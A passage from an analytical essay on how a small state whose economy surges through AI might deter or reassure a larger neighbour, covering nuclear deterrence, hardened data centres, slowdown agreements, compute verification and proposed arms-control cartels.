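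Being an irreplaceable supplier is a substitute for having a formal ally, because an attack on the supplier would also hurt its powerful customers. Segal reports that the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea and others hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain. Such an advantage protects a state while others need its product, but it may also make a neighbour want to control the factories. It would be less likely to deter a neighbour that expected the factories to survive a short war.

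Nuclear weapons give more lasting protection. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI-driven growth would not undo that protection. Like Winter-Levy, he cites North Korea, which without nuclear weapons would have needed a committed major-power ally. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

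The smaller state usually cares more about its survival than its neighbour cares about conquering it. But Fearon allows that AI could help a state take territory from an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, or less important territory from one that does. A small state without nuclear weapons also faces the commitment problem while it tries to build them. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor because it feared what Iraq could do once the reactor was working.

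Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three kinds: making attacks harder, threatening to punish them and rewarding restraint. RAND's 2025 study favoured dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for AI systems that can withstand an attack. A small state can bury its computers, but it can't disperse them far. The construction period could also be dangerous, because a neighbour considering an attack would want to strike before the shelters were finished.

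### How a rising state could reassure its neighbour

Patell and Guest studied how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and found two obstacles. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial to a country that had become vastly richer and stronger, and the country's intentions could change along with its leaders. Public promises are therefore weak evidence of restraint, since an aggressive government could make the same promises and break them once it was strong.

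They think removing the ability to do harm would be more effective, though technically difficult. A state might, for example, build limits into its hardware so that its AI could not acquire certain capabilities. They also expect reassurance to be much easier when rivals are unsure what AI can do or think the leader's advantage will be temporary. A small state should also find it easier to reassure a larger neighbour, which is less likely to believe that the small state could conquer and occupy its whole territory.

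The smaller state could also hand over something now that keeps its value later. In the two-period example, war brings the larger state 1.4 and the first period of peace brings it at most 1, so it needs 0.4 from the second. A permanent stake in the gas field worth 0.4 in that period would be enough to keep the peace if the smaller state could not take it back. The equivalent in an AI economy might be data centres that the smaller state paid for but built on its neighbour's territory. The neighbour would share in the growth while the agreement held, and could keep the data centres if the smaller state broke it. The smaller state would give up some of its lead but be much better off than after a war.

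### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to develop AI more slowly would reduce the larger neighbour's temptation to attack, because power would shift over more years. It would also give that neighbour time to adopt AI, so a small state that joined would give up much of its chance to overtake.

Two neighbours can sometimes inspect each other without outside help. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil, which has more than four times Argentina's population, set up a joint agency to check that their nuclear materials were for peaceful use. A similar agreement on AI might reassure both sides, but it would not stop other countries from moving ahead. Shulman thinks a slowdown needs the great powers, because otherwise a country with looser rules could take the gains. The great powers also control most of the chips that such a country would need.

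Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, describes how states could verify such an agreement. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so if inspectors know where the advanced chips are, they can ask each country to account for what its chips have done. The aim is to reduce "dark compute", computing power whose use nobody has explained, to an acceptable level. Special hardware could confirm that an AI system still had agreed properties without revealing its secrets. He thinks this could work for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones.

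A state that broke the rules could lose access to new chips, face tariffs or have its existing chips switched off remotely. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten force. Brundage distinguishes such force from a preventive strike because it would follow the breach of a clear standard. A small state that had no part in setting the standard might see little difference, especially if its larger neighbour belonged to the coalition.

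Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter, think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because its civilian and military uses are often identical. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This might make a neighbour's weapons easier to monitor, but it would not slow the economic growth that paid for them.

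Researchers disagree about whether a slowdown would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety. The commitment problem partly supports Brundage, because a sudden shift in power is harder to settle by bargaining. Kreps's argument is stronger if a slowdown leaves rivals guessing about each other's progress.

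*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of games to study the race. Conditions for cooperation can arise when the games include dangers that all the players share, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. These shared dangers give the great powers a reason to agree even if neither trusts the other.

In late 2026 the inspection schemes and the cartel were still proposals, and no treaty limited how fast a state could develop AI. Brundage notes that past arms-control agreements took years to research, negotiate and carry out. If a small state's output began to double every year, the state would overtake a neighbour five times its size before even a three-year negotiation ended.
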